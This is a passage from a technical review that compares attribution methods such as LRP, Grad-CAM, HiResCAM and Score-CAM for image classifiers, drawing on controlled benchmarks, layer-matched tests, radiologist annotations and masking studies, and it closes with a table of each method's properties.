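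In the example pictures from Mamalakis and colleagues, the composite rule's heatmaps correlated with the correct answer at 0.8 to 0.9. Adding the flat rule in the lowest layers reduced the correlation to about 0.7. The correlation was 0.5 to 0.6 for LRP-0 and 0.1 to 0.2 for z+. They report that the composite rule was also the best, and z+ the worst, across a larger sample.

The z+ rule located the frames but incorrectly gave all of them the same sign. In one picture, the square frames cover 270 pixels and the circular frame 180. A map that marked all 450 pixels equally and left the rest blank would have a correlation of only 0.19 with the correct map, about what z+ achieved. CLEVR-XAI has no region that counts against the answer, so the same error does not affect results there. The z+ rule may be good enough for a user who only wants to know which objects the network used, but it cannot show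 which of them lowered the score.

Mamalakis and colleagues also tested how the way software prepares the pixels affects the maps. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, which gave the frames a value of 0 and the background a value of −1, and adjusted the first layer's biases so that the network's predictions stayed the same. LRP-0, z+ and the ordinary composite rule multiply by the pixel's value, so they gave the inside of the frames no relevance and highlighted only the edges. The composite rule with the flat rule gave much the same map as before. The $z^B$ rule should also avoid this problem because it takes the range of pixel values into account. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer would not change, because the activations after the input stay the same.

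### Heatmaps in places the network cannot see

One can also control the network instead of the picture. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-16 in which the first dense layer's weights for the lowest 9 of the 14 feature-map rows were fixed at zero. Because the remaining rows also draw on pixels further down, only a strip 54 pixels high at the bottom of the picture, or 24 per cent of it, has no influence at all. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 71.5 per cent without the zeros.

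They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. The score is the size of the heatmap in the strip as a percentage of the size of the whole heatmap, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct map scores 0, and a uniformly bright map would score 49.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated pictures |
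|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method with one weight per channel marked the animal that the network could not see. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class score, did slightly worse than a uniform map. A Grad-CAM map with a score of 22.7 has about 5 per cent of its squared brightness in the strip, so the scores are not shares of the heatmap.

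Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the error does not depend on training. They consider a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one dense layer that ignores the lower half of the picture. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not blank, including in the lower half. Each channel weight is an average over the whole channel and is as likely to be positive as negative. Grad-CAM applies the same weights to the locations the dense layer uses and those it ignores. At an ignored location, the weighted sum is therefore positive in about half of all random networks, and the final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average.

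HiResCAM gets a perfect score despite making the opposite error. Its map is zero in the lowest 9 rows, so the enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only the bottom 24 per cent has no influence on the prediction. Pixels in the strip between can affect the prediction through the convolutional layers, and HiResCAM can never show this. LRP could, because it follows the connections down to the pixels. The experiment did not include LRP, but LRP-0, LRP-γ and z+ pass no relevance through a weight of zero, so none would reach the bottom 24 per cent.

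### Comparing methods at the same layer

CAM methods usually explain only the head, while LRP usually explains the whole network. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer to separate the effect of the layer from that of the formula. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added LRP and increased the number of networks to seven, including VGG19 and ResNet-152. Its main LRP setting combined LRP-ε in the dense layers, z+ in the convolutional layers and $z^B$ at the input.

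One test used grids of four photographs, like those of Gairola and colleagues, and measured the share of each map's positive values that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A uniform map scores 0.25. The test included only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, so that each would contain strong evidence for its own class.

Grad-CAM did well at the last convolutional layer and poorly nearly everywhere else. At the input of VGG19, every CAM method except LayerCAM had a median score below 0.25. Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, was very noisy at the pixels but about as good as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. The two methods give identical maps at that layer on ResNet-152, because it has global average pooling and one dense layer. VGG19 has several dense layers, so its architecture does not guarantee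 that the methods will perform similarly there. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage over a noisy pixel map therefore comes from the choice of layer rather than the formula.

Results from blurring the pixel maps support this explanation. On VGG19, smoothing gradient times input or Integrated Gradients with a wide Gaussian filter greatly improved their localisation. With a filter 257 pixels wide on pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, Integrated Gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Smoothing also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures. Positive and negative pixel values that look like noise can add up to a sensible value for the region, much as the relevance flowing down from a cell adds up to that cell's value.

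Blurring did not work for gradient times input in networks with batch normalisation, including a version of VGG19 to which Rao and colleagues had added it. They suggest that batch normalisation makes the signs of the activations nearly random and shifts the evidence into the biases. In LRP terms, the biases would then absorb relevance that blurring cannot recover.

The composite rule was the only method to score highly at every depth. To find out why, Rao and colleagues replaced z+ in the convolutional layers with LRP-γ and varied γ. Localisation was poor for values up to 0.01, especially at the pixels, but good for the commonly used 0.25, as it was for z+. They conclude that a strong preference for positive contributions preserves the signs from the last layer down to the pixels. The score at the pixels then depends mainly on the quality of the last-layer map, as one would expect if a composite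 map is a coarse map with a fixed texture filled in.

A second test, DiFull, passes the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own head, so the score for one cannot depend on the other three. Two photographs in opposite corners show the same class, and Grad-CAM highlighted both, as it had with the two animals, although only one could affect the score. The gradient-based pixel methods and LRP were nearly perfect, and LayerCAM also avoided this error. Rao and colleagues point out that passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can highlight only the right photograph and still mark the wrong parts of it.

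Even this guarantee applies only to the network as written. For example, a network with two positive inputs might compute $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $S = h_1 - h_2$. The score equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. If both inputs are 1, LRP-0 gives them relevances of 1 and 0. The z+ rule drops $h_2$ because it lowers the score, and gives each input 0.5. Rao and colleagues show that an equivalent network can be built in a similar way for images, so that pixels with no influence receive high relevance.

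### Comparisons with doctors' annotations

Grad-CAM looks much better when judged against doctors' outlines. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, researchers tested seven methods, including LRP, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, against two radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally came closest. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings for comparison. Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 24 per cent lower than theirs, and its highest point lay inside the outline 29 per cent less often. It did worst on small or irregular findings such as lung lesions, for which its IoU was 76 per cent lower than the radiologists'.

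This result is compatible with Grad-CAM's failure on CLEVR-XAI, because a finding in the lung is often a large, blurred area, and a smooth blob overlaps with it better than scattered pixels do. Converting a heatmap to an outline also involves a threshold, which breaks a fine LRP map into many small pieces. The researchers ran LRP only on DenseNet-121, and the experiments with γ show how much a different rule could have changed its score. The comparison did not apply the methods at the same layer, so it supports using Grad-CAM to roughly locate large findings but gives little reason to think its formula is more faithful than LRP's.

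*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compares heatmaps with eye-tracking recordings of radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists looked mostly at the central parts of the image, so a heatmap concentrated there gets a good overlap score whatever the X-ray contains. Such a test therefore needs a fixed blob in the middle of the image as a baseline.

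### What overlap and masking can show

A faithful map overlaps poorly with the object when the network relied on the background, such as the rails under a train. Arras and colleagues add that a network that uses the object may need only part of it, and a faithful map then has a lower IoU because it leaves out the rest.

Controlled images remove most of these alternatives. The grey surface in CLEVR is uniform and contains no clue to the answer. Objects often overlap, so the network can't easily identify a shape from the empty space around it. Arras and colleagues also repeated the test using only questions about colour, for which the evidence must lie on the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 and Grad-CAM's was still 0.09, so the ranking doesn't depend on a doubtful assumption about where the evidence is.

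The masks leave out the objects' shadows, which might help to identify a shape. Even a network that is right 99 per cent of the time may compute its answer slightly differently from how its designers intended. The larger uncertainty is whether results from a small network apply to a deep one. Mamalakis and colleagues saw only moderate noise in LRP-0's maps of circles and squares, but the maps were too noisy to interpret in a network almost twice as deep, trained to count bands of water vapour in climate simulations.

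Masking tests can use ordinary photographs, but the masked pictures are unlike the training data. In pathology images, which show stained tissue under a microscope, a blanked-out patch looks like no tissue at all. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that this distorts the result. Rao and colleagues note that the shape and position of a removed patch can also influence the prediction, so they cut connections inside the network instead. Retraining the network on masked pictures makes them familiar, but the test then applies to the retrained network rather than the one that needs explaining.

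For medical use, Innani and colleagues ask separately whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction and whether the region makes sense to a pathologist. Overlap scores tend to merge these two questions. A heatmap that correctly shows a classifier relying on the edge of the slide passes the first test and fails the second, but a hospital may need exactly that information.

### Why the scores cannot form one ranking

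The same method can score well or poorly depending on the protocol. Grad-CAM had a mass accuracy of 0.09 on CLEVR-XAI. On lung CT scans, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and radiologists' outlines, with the heatmap's highest point inside the outline in 91 per cent of cases. On the chest X-rays, Grad-CAM's IoU for medical devices such as tubes was 0.16. These tests used different networks, images and targets, so an average of their results would not be a meaningful measure of Grad-CAM.

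A uniform map, which gives no information about location, also scores differently on each test. It scores 0.25 on a grid of four photographs. On CLEVR-XAI, it scores the fraction of the picture that the object covers, which is usually small. In the test with the unseen strip, where lower scores are better, it scores 49. Results also depend on the layer, the LRP rules, the threshold and the baseline image, any of which can matter more than the choice between two methods.

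Despite attempts at standardisation, Eshghi and colleagues still described the evaluation of CAM methods as fragmented in 2026, and they compare only numbers obtained under a shared or clearly labelled protocol. Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies in pathology and recommend choosing a method for the clinical question instead of looking for one that is best overall. In their classification, CAM and Grad-CAM provide coarse maps for a class and LRP provides fine-grained ones, but all three are sensitive to differences between scanners, stains and institutions.

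The properties that follow from each method's design are easier to compare than the scores. In the table, a "partial" backward pass stops at the chosen layer, and a "full" one continues to the pixels.

| Method | Resolution | Class sensitivity | Passes for one heatmap | Changes to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Grid of the last convolutional layer | From the dense layer's weights | 1 forward | Global average pooling and one dense layer; other heads need replacing and retraining |
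| Grad-CAM | Grid of the chosen layer, best at the last | From average gradients; can mark unused locations | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | None |
| HiResCAM | Grid of the chosen layer | From the gradient at each location | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | None |
| Score-CAM | Grid of the chosen layer | Limited, since all channel weights are positive | 1 forward per channel, plus the first | None |
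| Eigen-CAM | Grid of the chosen layer | None | 1 forward | None |
| LRP-0 | Pixels | Present, but noisy in deep networks | 1 forward, 1 full backward | None; merging batch normalisation leaves the outputs unchanged |
| LRP, z+ throughout | Pixels | Very weak for a fixed image | 1 forward, 1 full backward | As for LRP-0 |
| LRP, composite rule | Pixels | Mostly in the strength of each region; weak on ResNet-50 | 1 forward, 1 full backward | As for LRP-0 |
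| Relevance-CAM | Grid of the chosen layer, including early ones | From a contrast with other classes | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | As for LRP-0 |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM's weights | Pixels, or any layer above them | From the channel weights; fine pattern nearly fixed | 1 forward, about 2 backward | As for LRP-0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixels | From Grad-CAM; the fine detail adds little | 1 forward, about 2 backward | None |
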